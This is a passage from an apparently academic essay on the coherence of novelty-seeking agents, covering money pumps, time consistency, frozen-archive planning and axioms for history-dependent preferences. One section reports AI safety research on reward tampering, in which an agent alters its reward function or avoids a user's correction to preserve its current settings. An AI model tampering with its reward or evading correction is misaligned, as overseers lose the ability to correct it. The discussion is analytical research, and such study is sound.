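By this principle, "A again" and "A for the first time" are different outcomes unless rationality requires indifference between them, and it is hard to see why it would. Many people, for example, enjoy a detective story more before they know the ending. They probably value the surprise, though, and an agent that earns points for novelty alone may have no such further reason to prefer a first occurrence. Even so, Gustafsson's objection to sunk costs doesn't apply here, because it concerns an opportunity the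 agent no longer has, whereas a repeat differs from a first occurrence in what has actually happened.

Gustafsson's discussion of a mother with one treat and two children supports this reading. The mother does not mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. The economist Mark Machina used this example to argue that a rational agent may take account of possibilities that are no longer open. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. An outcome can therefore include facts about the past if it is rational to care about them.

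The principle also limits which cycles can be removed by redescribing the outcomes. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle can be avoided by treating "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering" as two outcomes. Gustafsson argues that the difference this person may rationally care about is the cowardice, so the two outcomes are staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one. If the person also prefers mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward, the preferences are cyclic again and the person can be money-pumped.

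Including the archive in the description of outcomes removes the apparent money pump against an ordinary novelty seeker, because its preferences then contain no cycle. Some agents can still be pumped. For example, an agent that preferred a first A to a first B, a first B to a first C, and a first C to a first A would lose money trading tickets for these outcomes, however accurately it recorded its past.

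A windowed agent treats an item it has forgotten exactly like one it has never had. The principle allows these to be different outcomes, but it doesn't require the agent to prefer one of them. A critic would have to show that this indifference is irrational, which seems difficult, since plenty of people enjoy a favourite meal as much as ever after a few weeks without it.

### Memory and decision-tree separability

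The upfront pump also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. One objection is that this seems to rule out memory. An agent with cyclic preferences could look at the whole tree, choose the outcome where it keeps A for free, remember that plan and refuse every offer.

Gustafsson discusses several versions of this strategy, known as resolute choice, and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, keeping to the plan means acting against its preferences. If it has changed its preferences to suit the plan, it has given up the cyclic preferences that the money-pump argument is meant to rule out. A third version treats "A and keeping to the plan" as a separate outcome. Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan is no reason to follow it.

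These replies will not persuade someone who thinks keeping to a plan is worthwhile in itself. They also concern rationality, so they don't show that a trader could take money from an agent built to follow its plans. But a novelty seeker does not need resolute choice to avoid the pump, because separability lets an agent consider what it actually did when choosing, and excludes only what it could have done but no longer can.

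Suppose the agent has A, B and C in a permanent archive and is deciding whether to buy A again. It can stop with a total of 1.6 or continue and end with a total of 1.4. Both trajectories include its actual past, so it can compare them without considering any branch it did not take.

Remembering events affects an agent's choices differently from remembering missed opportunities. Suppose an agent could reach the same archive either after turning down an offer of D or without ever receiving that offer. A novelty seeker would make the same choices afterwards in both cases, because its archive records only what it has had. Keeping an archive therefore doesn't violate separability. Thornley's policy for preferential gaps does, because an agent that follows it may choose differently in the two cases.

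### Cycling in novelty search

Researchers often say that the archive stops novelty search from cycling, or returning to behaviours it has already explored. An archive that discards old entries may not prevent this. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, tested the idea by rescoring one generation's population by the standards of later generations. These scores should fall and stay low if the algorithm keeps track of old behaviours. A later rise means that old behaviours have become novel again and the search may return to them.

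In a simple maze, with an archive of up to 10,000 entries, the scores of old populations stayed low. In a harder task, a simulated four-legged robot had to visit three areas of a large maze, and the algorithm described each route with 32 numbers. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the scores of old populations all fell at first but later rose, once to above their original level. Larger archives reduced the problem.

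Salehi and colleagues also tested a method with no archive. It compares the outputs of two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs for behaviours the search has already found, so a large difference suggests a new behaviour. Old behaviours regained less novelty with this method than with any of the three archives.

The evidence that cycling does harm is weaker. The researchers ran each version of the robot task only three times, and every version was solved within the first hundred generations. The archives grew by ten entries per generation, so even the smallest archive would not have been full by then. The experiment shows that old behaviours can become novel again, but not that this made the task harder to solve.

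Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, later objected to the usual explanation of what archives do. They argue that returning to explored areas is often desirable, because reaching a new area may require a rare mutation, which is more likely if the search often returns to the right starting point. A large archive can encourage such returns.

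Their demonstration uses an artificial problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. The algorithm measures novelty by straight-line distance instead of distance along the curve, which favours the outer part of the spiral, and mutations also tend to lead outwards. Without an archive, the search stayed near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, it moved outwards and back towards the centre in smaller and smaller swings until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed because they were too small to drive the search all the way back. Consistent success required more than 1,000 entries.

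The two studies are compatible, because a search can go back to an area it has already explored for different reasons. A small archive may have lost its record of the area, so old behaviours score as if they were new. On the spiral, the large archive still records the centre, but the outer part is now so crowded that gaps near the centre are more novel. Going back therefore does not by itself show that a search is wasting effort, which depends on whether it finds behaviours that a complete record would also count as new.

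Systems that reward winning can also cycle. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in a game called Core War. If one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, a search that has to beat only the latest champion could cycle through all three forever and win every time, much like a novelty seeker whose archive is too short. To prevent this, the method makes each new program compete against all the previous champions, following earlier research on self-play. Programs evolved against a single opponent each beat only about 28% of a set of human-designed programs, but over many rounds against the growing list of champions, the new programs could handle a wider range of human designs.

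## Planning while the archive changes

A novelty seeker avoids the standard money pump because it foresees how its outputs will change its archive. An agent with the same scoring rule but without this foresight can pay to end up with less. This is a fault in its planning, though it is easy to mistake for the way novelty scores normally depend on the past.

### History-dependence and time inconsistency

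An objective is history-dependent if the value of an output depends on what came before it. An agent is time-inconsistent if it abandons its own plan without having learned anything unexpected. Either can occur without the other, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contains an example of each case.

In one example, a consumer eats pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same food twice in a row. The value of pizza tonight therefore depends on last night's dinner. But the consumer can plan a week of dinners on Monday and have no reason to change the plan on Thursday.

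In the other example, an agent can wait or collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent only cares about the current step and the next one. At the first step, it plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step, it also considers the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again. It keeps waiting and never collects a reward, although no archive is involved.

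Lattimore and Hutter let an agent's weights on future rewards change as it ages. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent if, after any history, the weights from every earlier age recommend the same action as its current ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds in every environment exactly when the weights at each age are proportional to the original weights:

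d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

A fixed end date passes this test, and so does discounting by a constant factor γ per step. A horizon that moves forward with the agent fails, as does hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Hyperbolic discounting can explain why many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The theorem allows each reward to depend on the whole history, so it covers novelty scores. An archive does not make an agent time-inconsistent if the agent predicts its rewards correctly and its weights pass the test.

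Time-inconsistent agents can pay for plans they don't carry out. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an agent buys a gym membership to exercise, but then prefers to go home. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions.

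### Why a full planner keeps to its plan

A full planner looks ahead and accounts for how its own outputs will change the archive. It maximises the expected value of u, the total score of a trajectory. Suppose it has reached history h and is considering a continuation f. The total is

u(h·f) = u(h) + the scores that f earns, starting from the archive that h left behind.

The term u(h) is the same for every continuation, so the one with the highest remaining score also gives the highest total. If the planner originally intended f but preferred g on reaching h, replacing f with g in the original plan would have raised its expected total by the probability of h times the difference between their scores. But the original plan already had the highest possible expected total, so g can at most be as good as f.

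A plan here specifies what to do after every history the agent considers possible. If a coin lands tails, the agent follows the part of the plan for tails without changing the plan. It would need a new plan only if something it had ruled out happened, such as an announcement that repeats now earn points.

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves the same result for a curious agent whose reward is information gain, a measure of how much its beliefs about the environment change. If the agent has a fixed lifespan, maximising the information still to come also maximises the expected information gained over its whole life. The result depends on taking expectations, because the gains from separate steps add up only on average. An observation can give the agent a positive gain while moving its beliefs back towards where they started.

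### Two rooms and a locked door

A greedy planner picks the output with the highest current score and ignores later steps. A frozen-archive planner looks ahead, but scores all future outputs against the current archive. After each step, it updates the archive and plans again.

Suppose an agent has three steps and must first choose between two rooms. The left room contains one item that scores 1.0, and the right room contains three different items that score 0.8 each. Repeated items score 0, and the door locks behind the agent.

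| Planner | Value it gives to left | Value it gives to right | Choice | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 0.8 | Left | 1.0 |
| Frozen-archive | 3.0 | 2.4 | Left | 1.0 |
| Full | 1.0 | 2.4 | Right | 2.4 |

The frozen-archive planner values the left room at 3.0 because today's archive doesn't contain the item there, so it expects to score 1.0 three times. It then scores 1.0 once and nothing afterwards.

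It would even accept a penalty of 0.5 to enter the left room, since 3.0 − 0.5 is still more than 2.4. It would end up with 0.5, although it could have had 2.4 without a penalty. The greedy planner would refuse the same penalty, because the left room would then be worth only 0.5 at the first step, compared with 0.8 on the right. It would go right and collect the full 2.4, so looking ahead with the wrong archive can be worse than not looking ahead.

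If the door stays open and moving is free, all three planners can earn 2.6, the highest possible total. The frozen-archive planner starts on the left, finds that the item there has lost its value, and takes two items on the right. Replanning after each step corrects the mistake as long as the agent can still act on the new plan.

A trader can exploit the change of plan by charging for movement. Suppose the agent starts with a free pass to the right room. The trader offers to swap it for a pass to the left room for 0.5, and the agent accepts. After scoring 1.0 there, the agent values the left room at 0 and the right room at 1.6, so it pays 1.0 to swap back. It collects two items on the right and finishes with 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, but it would have had 2.4 if it had refused both swaps. A full planner would pay at most 0.2 for the two swaps together, because the detour adds only that much to its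 total.

### Where the incoherence lies

On any single day, the frozen-archive planner maximises the expected value of a fixed total, so its preferences satisfy all four VNM axioms. The next day it does the same with a different archive, so its preferences on the two days can conflict.

With the door open, suppose the agent takes the left item first. There are two ways to continue, and the planners value them as follows:

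| After the left item | Frozen, before step 1 | Frozen, before step 2 | Full, before step 1 | Full, before step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left item twice more | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two items on the right | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The full planner's values all fall by 1.0 between the two steps, because it has already collected that point, so the difference between the two continuations remains 1.6. The frozen-archive planner's ranking reverses, so no single utility function on trajectories can represent both of its rankings. The two rankings therefore cannot belong to the kind of single "grand preference" over life paths that Haskell describes.

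The VNM axioms apply to each ranking separately, so calling the frozen-archive planner incoherent requires a substantive further assumption, time consistency. That assumption is hard to reject here, because the planner's ranking changed when the left item entered the archive, an event that was already known when the plan was made.

An agent can use an old archive and still be coherent. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. They distinguish several objectives, including one that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step and another that scores every step by the person's initial preferences. If archives take the place of preferences, the first corresponds to a full planner and the second to an agent that always compares its outputs with the archive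 it started with. This second agent would take the left item three times, count 3.0 points, and never change its plan, so it is time-consistent but useless for finding new things. The frozen-archive planner is inconsistent because it freezes a new archive every day.

Carroll and colleagues argue that adding a person's changing preferences to the state does not settle which of those preferences an AI system should serve. In their example, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The comparison between people and novelty scores is limited because the designer of a novelty score has already settled the corresponding question by choosing to score each output against the archive at that moment.

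### Wrong preferences or wrong predictions

The frozen-archive planner's goal may be to produce outputs that are new by today's standard, in which case its preferences change from day to day. Alternatively, its goal may be a high total of the scores it will actually receive, but it predicts those scores badly. In that case, its underlying preferences are consistent and only its forecasts are wrong.

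Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give the second explanation for a common human mistake. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the amount. If u(c, s) is the utility of consuming c in state s, a person who is now in state s′ predicts

(1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the prediction is correct. At α = 1 the person plans as if future tastes will be the same as current ones, which is what the frozen-archive planner does with its archive.

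In one of the experiments they review, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack if it would arrive when they could expect to be hungry, and 42% did if it would arrive just after lunch. Among those who had just eaten, 26% picked an unhealthy snack to receive just after lunch. The hungry workers allowed for most, but not all, of the change in their appetite.

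In the two rooms, an agent with this bias predicts that each repeat of the left item will score α. It values the left room at 1 + 2α and the right room at 2.4, so a moderate error in predicting the archive's effect is harmless here. The agent chooses the wrong room only if α is above 0.7, and it would pay the fee of 0.5 only if α is above 0.95.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a biased person may revise a plan without new information, even though their true preferences are time-consistent. But keeping to a plan doesn't prove that it was good. In their three-period model of habit formation, the bias can lead someone to spend too much early in life and still leave the plan for the remaining periods unchanged.

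For a novelty seeker, the prediction reading seems more natural if the agent learns from the scores it receives, since it would discover its mistake from them. The other reading fits an agent whose designers wrote the frozen archive into the objective. The agent's behaviour in the two rooms is the same under either reading.

A full planner must both see the archive and update it inside its plan. In the SOFE experiments, agents explored better when they could see their visit counts, but a frozen-archive planner also sees its archive and fails because it does not make those updates. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction in tests on 50 Atari games. The tests include a time-consistent agent, a time-inconsistent agent, and an agent that receives the current time step as an input but still uses time-inconsistent weights.

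### When freezing the archive is a good approximation

For the curious agent of Sun and colleagues, the computation needed for full planning grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With four actions and ten possible observations per step, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁶ sequences. Sun and colleagues therefore study a method that needs less computation, for environments with a finite number of states. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It makes a plan with these counts frozen, takes one step, updates the counts and plans again. The computation for each plan grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

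If c is the smallest total count for any action in any state, the frozen plan's estimate of an action's value differs from the true value by at most K/c², where K is a constant that depends on the number of states and the discount factor. The approximation is good when counts are large because one more observation changes little. The error also shrinks as counts grow under a count bonus of 1/√N. Freezing the count predicts 3.0 points for producing an unfamiliar output three times, while the actual total is 2.28. For an output the agent has already made 100 times, the prediction is too high by only about 0.5%. A first-visit bonus drops to zero after one visit, so a plan that freezes the archive predicts a full bonus for the next repeat when the actual bonus is zero.

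The counts must also be able to grow everywhere. Sun and colleagues prove that the frozen and full values converge if the agent can always reach any state from any other. If part of the environment is cut off, the counts there never increase, and the proof no longer applies. The locked door is a simple example. The frozen-archive planner makes its worst mistakes early, when the archive is nearly empty, and in places it cannot leave.

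### Greedy choice and the taste for variety

If every output is always available without penalty, a frozen-archive planner makes the same choices as a greedy one. Its best plan is to repeat the highest-scoring output, so it starts with that output. The fatigue model of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues shows how poorly greedy choices can perform over a long run.

The payoff from an action in this model is

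basic payoff × (1 − f × the action's share of past choices),

where f is the strength of fatigue, between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it γ, which here stands for the discount factor.) Take the same basic payoffs as before, 1 for action a and 10 for action b, with f = 1. A greedy planner keeps choosing b until its payoff has fallen to that of a. In the long run it chooses b 10/11 of the time and a 1/11 of the time. Both then pay 10/11, so its average is about 0.91.

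The best fixed mix uses each action half the time, so it matches simple alternation's average of 2.75, about three times the greedy planner's. The greedy planner ignores how each use of b lowers the value of all later uses of b. In the long run it equalises (1 − f × share) × basic payoff across the actions it uses, while the best mix equalises (1 − 2f × share) × basic payoff. The extra f accounts for how much one more use of an action lowers the payoff of its other uses.

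The greedy planner still does poorly when fatigue is weaker. At f = 0.9 it always chooses b, whose payoff falls towards 1, while the best fixed mix averages about 3.05. Once f exceeds 0.45, the best mix includes a.

The greedy planner loses in this example because it ignores the future. Nothing in the example requires a change of plan, although the paper lists "time-inconsistent preferences" among its keywords. A decision maker who wants the highest long-run average has the same aim at every step, because any finite number of past choices eventually stops affecting that average.

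### Agents that optimise their current reward function

AI safety researchers have proposed something similar to a frozen archive. An agent that can alter the program that calculates its reward may get more reward by doing so than by carrying out its task. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy in which the agent simulates the likely results of its plans and evaluates them with its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to prefer a future in which a different function would give higher rewards.

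Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a change of utility function. Let Sₜ be the state at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). An agent that chooses at time k and optimises its current reward function maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. Its plans may change whenever the settings change, so it can be time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions:

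- An agent that considers time inconsistency foresees that its later choices will follow later settings. It may therefore try to keep its current settings.
- An agent that ignores time inconsistency plans as if its current settings will govern all its later choices. It has no reason to protect or alter them.

A grid containing rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the reward function corrected by visiting the user, or change it by standing on certain tiles. A standard agent changes the reward function so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both. The version that considers time inconsistency avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. The version that ignores it does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

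The comparison with novelty seeking holds if the archive counts as part of the settings Θ. The frozen-archive planner is then the version that ignores time inconsistency. The version that anticipates it would behave even more strangely in the two rooms. Suppose the door is open, but the agent can pay to lock itself in the left room. By today's archive, three steps on the left are worth 3.0. The agent foresees that if the door stays open, it will go right after the first step, for a total of 2.6 by the same archive. It would therefore pay up to 0.4 for the lock, even though the lock reduces the score it actually receives from 2.6 to 1.0.

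The comparison fails because a change of settings means something different in each case. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a change is either a correction by the user or interference by the agent, and it makes sense to ask which settings are intended. An archive is supposed to change with every output, so an agent that ignores these changes is no longer pursuing the objective its designer gave it. The guarantees of Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward at time t depends on the state and not on the settings at time t. If the archive is part of the settings, a novelty score violates this assumption, because the score at time t depends on the archive at that time.

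Moving the archive from the settings into the state removes the conflict. The current reward function is then the fixed rule "compare each output with the archive at that moment". An agent that optimises this rule is a full planner, and it goes right when the door locks. But the remedy then protects only the scoring rule, and the agent may still have a reason to tamper with the archive.

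## What a novelty preference rules out

A full planner with a fixed scoring rule satisfies the VNM axioms, keeps to its plans and avoids the standard money pump. These results all depend on assigning each trajectory a number. But any behaviour is optimal under some assignment of numbers to trajectories, so calling a novelty seeker coherent may give no information about what it will do.

### The emptiness objection

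Suppose a program composes A on prime-numbered days and B on all other days, whatever its archive contains. The program maximises a utility function that gives a trajectory one point for each day that fits this pattern. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a program that composes only A, or for one that follows a list of random digits.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examined the dispute and largely agreed with Shah. Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. As with the earlier circular trades, the trip wastes money if outcomes are states of the world at one moment, but may just reflect a preference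 for round trips if outcomes are whole trajectories. On the second view, no series of choices could count as incoherent.

Restricting outcomes to snapshots has problems too. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether this has happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Snapshots also never repeat exactly. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so even the round trip ends in a different state. Ngo concluded that formal coherence predicts real-world behaviour poorly, and later expressed doubts about these two definitions but stood by the general argument.

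The objection concerns observed choices. Preferences over hypothetical lotteries can still violate independence, for example when an agent values the entropy of the overall distribution across runs. But the objection does apply to the claim that a novelty seeker is coherent because its behaviour maximises some function of trajectories.

The novelty seeker's utility function is less arbitrary than the one for prime-numbered days, because the designer writes the novelty scoring rule before the program runs. An observer can write the utility function for prime-numbered days only after watching that program behave. A score that depends on the past only through an archive also cannot fit every possible behaviour.

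### A toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a coherence theorem for an agent that moves through a series of states, where each action leads to a known next state. The agent's policy may depend only on the current state and the time. Only the state at the final time T has value.

The theorem states that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value. In that case, every policy is optimal and the problem is trivial.

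For example, suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms each minute, and its policy is always to stay where it is. In room 1 it could go to room 2 but doesn't, so room 1 must be worth at least as much as room 2. It also stays in room 2 when it could go to room 1, so the two rooms must be worth the same. The same argument applies to every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only if it makes no difference where the robot ends up.

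The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best state that the agent can reach next:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t+1), over all S′ reachable from S in one step.

Suppose two states at the same timestep can each lead to either X or Y, and the policy chooses X from one and Y from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. The policy can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value, so the final states it reaches from X and from Y must also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for uniform values. Otherwise, the final states fall into groups that the policy never ranks in a cycle, and numbering these groups from worst to best gives non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

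This argument involves no trades, so the result holds whether or not anyone would try to money-pump the agent. The result requires two restrictions, and dropping either one brings back the emptiness objection.

One assumption is that nothing earns a reward before the end. If the robot gets a large enough reward for every minute it stays in the same room, staying put is optimal whatever the final rooms are worth. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field, which can take any form given the right arrangement of charges but must obey much stricter equations in a vacuum. Similarly, coherence restricts behaviour mainly where the goal assigns no immediate reward. An earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, makes a similar point about the values an agent assigns to states, which are much less arbitrary when only long-term utility counts.

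The other restriction is that different paths can lead to the same state. If each state records its entire history, "room 1 after starting in room 1" and "room 1 after starting in room 2" are different states, and no two paths ever merge. We can then make any policy optimal using values on final states alone, by subtracting one point from each final state for every departure from the policy on the only path to it. Ngo's sunburned traveller is an informal version of this problem.

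Wentworth and Lorell think that people who make the emptiness objection usually misunderstand coherence, which concerns utility over something specific. This is a good reply once there is a reason to focus on particular outcomes. We would have to argue separately for such a reason in the case of an unknown future AI system, but the designer of a system with a novelty score has already supplied one by deciding what the archive records.

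### Where paths merge

An archive that ignores order records more than the latest output but less than the whole history. Composing A and then B leaves the same archive as composing B and then A. If one of these two melodies is composed each day for ten days, there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 archives, one for each number of A's from 0 to 10. The archive with five of each melody can result from 252 different histories.

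Novelty rewards given at each step can also be treated as a single reward at the end, as the toy theorem requires, if their total does not depend on order and there is no discounting. The total then equals the gain in some function f between the first archive and the last. Without these conditions, rewards at every step would normally weaken the theorem.

Suppose a program composes three melodies and its score has this form. After AB, it can finish with the archive ABC or ABD, and the same two archives are available after BA. If it chooses C after AB, then f(ABC) must be at least f(ABD). If it chooses D after BA, the reverse must hold, so both choices are optimal only if the two archives tie. They don't tie if the first performance of C earns 2 points and that of D earns 1, so this behaviour cannot be optimal. A utility function on whole trajectories could explain it by giving the sequences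 ABC and BAD the highest values.

How much of the past an agent needs to remember depends on the scoring rule. Haskell derives the memory from the agent's preferences instead of choosing it in advance. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the agent is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and if they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that this gives the smallest memory that lets the agent's preferences be evaluated step by step. The method merges AB with BA when it is applied to the points still to come. For a first-visit bonus, it also merges AAB with ABB, because the bonuses for A and B are used up in both histories.

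### The same-archive test

Nearest-neighbour scores do not sum to the change in any function of the archive, so the toy theorem does not cover them directly. A more general test requires only that the archive, the surroundings and the time left determine all future scores.

Let h and h′ be two histories that leave the same archive, the same surroundings and the same number of steps. Write W(g) for the total score that a continuation g earns from that point. It is the same after both histories, because g starts from the same archive and changes it in the same way. For any two continuations g and k,

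u(h·g) − u(h·k) = W(g) − W(k) = u(h′·g) − u(h′·k).

The points already earned cancel on each side, so a full planner must rank its continuations identically after both histories. If chance affects the results, replacing W with its expected value gives the same conclusion.

This holds even if the order of outputs affected the score so far. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the orders 1, 2, 4 and 4, 2, 1 earned 4 and 7 points but left the same archive of 0, 1, 2 and 4. In either case, an output of 8 would now score 4 and an output of 3 would score 1, so the 3-point difference has no effect on what the system should do next.

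An agent fails the test if it strictly prefers C to D after A then B, but D to C after B then A, with everything else equal. No formula that scores novelty against that archive can produce both preferences, whether it uses distances, counts or something else. An agent that prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday doesn't fail, because the archive has changed in between.

The test can rule out almost all policies. Suppose a program chooses between A and B on each of ten days, and a policy specifies its choice after every possible history. There are 1,023 such histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Only 55 combinations of archive and day are possible, so at most 2⁵⁵ policies make the same choice whenever the archive and day are the same. Except where options tie, a full planner must follow one of these policies.

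But the test checks only whether the archive contains everything about past outputs that influences the agent's choices. An agent can pass without seeking novelty. For example, a program that always composes A passes, and so does one that always repeats its most frequent melody. An agent can also pass without planning well. Greedy and frozen-archive planners both pass because they base their choices on the current archive, surroundings and time left.

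### When the test fails

A good full planner can make different choices after AB and BA if its archive is windowed, because the order of the archive's contents can matter even when the contents are the same. Suppose the archive keeps only the last two outputs. After AB, composing C pushes out A, so the program can score again with A but not with B, and the planner prefers C then A. After BA, composing C pushes out B, so the planner prefers C then B. To apply the test here, an observer has to compare histories whose last two outputs are the same and in the same order.

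Other archives can also depend on the order of outputs, for example if they have an entry threshold. When a neural network's weights serve as the archive, training on the same outputs in a different order usually produces different weights. The test is then inconclusive unless the resulting archives match.

Discounting matters if it affects how the archive records past outputs. Santos and colleagues (2025) showed that an agent whose objective depends on how often it visits each state can replace its history with a running tally of visits. It need not store the time separately, because the time can be calculated from the sum of the tally's entries. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to risk-averse agents. In one example, a robot tries to explore three rooms evenly but may break down on the way to the third. If it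 is cautious enough, it alternates between the two safe rooms.

The tally is still a sufficient memory for the cautious robot, but earlier visits carry more weight in it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the history AB gives A and B relative weights of 1 and 0.9, while BA gives them 0.9 and 1. The two histories produce the same tally only if there is no discounting.

Some attitudes to risk require the system to remember its past score as well. Suppose the system that has produced 1, 2 and 4 has one step left and cares only about reaching a total of 8 points. It can produce 3 for a guaranteed 1 point, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of producing 8 for 4 points and otherwise produce a worthless repeat. It should take the guaranteed point if it already has 7 points, but if it has 4, only the gamble can get it to the total. This system satisfies the VNM axioms but doesn't maximise its expected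 novelty score, so the test doesn't apply unless its past score is part of its state.

The test also assumes that the agent can see the archive, as it can in the experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues. An agent that must infer the archive may form different beliefs after AB and BA. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their proof also fails under this kind of uncertainty about the current state.

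Finally, an agent that finds C and D equally good may choose either, so choosing C after AB and D after BA does not prove that it has failed. An experimenter can check for a tie by offering a small reward for the option the agent did not choose. Suppose the agent still chooses C after AB when D earns an extra 0.1 points, and still chooses D after BA when C earns the extra points instead. Then C must be better than D by at least 0.1 after AB and worse by at least 0.1 after BA, which is impossible for any score based on the shared archive. For an imperfect planner, the reward must exceed the planner's typical error. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar allowance, since a policy within ε of the best possible value can reverse its choice between two options whose values differ by up to ε.

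### Axioms for a taste for variety

The same-archive test does not determine how the archive affects an agent's preferences. In *History-dependent Preferences*, Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026) study preferences in which an option's value depends on its share of past choices. They start from a complete and transitive ranking of option-history pairs, which can compare, for example, choosing A after AB with choosing A after BBB.

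No agent faces that choice, because it has only one past. But an experimenter could take copies of an agent through different histories and find the smallest payment each would accept instead of composing A. If a given payment is worth the same to the agent after every history, these amounts show how much it values A after each one. The table gives payments that would refute each of the main axioms.

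| Axiom | Requirement | Payments that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of permutations | Reordering the history does not change the value of A | 0.5 after AAB, 0.4 after BAA |
| Independence of self-concatenation | Repeating the whole history does not change the value of A | 0.6 after AB, 0.5 after ABAB |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Replacing the last output does not change the value of A, if neither the old output nor the new one is A | 0.6 after AB, 0.3 after AC |
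| Taste for variety | Adding another A to the end of the history never raises the value of A | 0.6 after AB, 0.7 after ABA |

The first two axioms hold if and only if the value of each option depends only on the shares of all the options in the history. If two histories have the same shares, repeating each enough times makes them equally long, and they then differ only in order. Adding the third axiom makes the value of A depend only on A's own share, so it no longer matters whether the other outputs were B or C. Taste for variety then means that this value never rises as A's share grows. A student who enjoys a new song more on the second hearing violates this condition. Dolgopolov and colleagues also consider weaker conditions under which enjoyment can rise before it falls.

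A count bonus violates independence of self-concatenation because it depends on how many times an option has occurred, while the axiom allows only the option's share of past outputs to matter. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N counts every A including the new one, another A earns 0.71 after AB and 0.58 after ABAB, although half of the past outputs are A in both cases. The bonus does satisfy a weaker version of the axiom, in which repeating a history may lower an option's value but not raise it.

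Other novelty scores violate different axioms. Nearest-neighbour distance violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the output 4 scores 3 against an archive of 0 and 1, but only 1 against an archive of 0 and 3. A windowed archive that keeps only the last output violates independence of permutations, because A counts as new after the sequence AB but not after BA.

Dolgopolov and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when memory is limited. Suppose only the last K outputs matter and the three independence axioms hold. If a history contains both A and B, repeating the whole history K times gives at least K copies of each. We can then reorder the result so that it ends with K copies of A or with K copies of B. The axioms treat these histories as equivalent, so a past of only A must have the same effect as a past of only B. History therefore has no effect. A windowed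 novelty score that responds to the past must violate at least one of the three axioms.

A first-visit bonus satisfies all four axioms in the table, but adding a single A to a history of a million B's lowers the score of the next A from 1 to 0. For their main theorem, Dolgopolov and colleagues add a continuity axiom, which rules out such sensitivity to small changes. It requires that enough repetitions of a history outweigh any fixed addition to it.

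The main theorem also requires consistency. Suppose A after history g is at least as good as B after history h, and g and h are equally long. The ranking must stay the same if g gains another A and h gains another B. With a few further conditions, the value of A must then be

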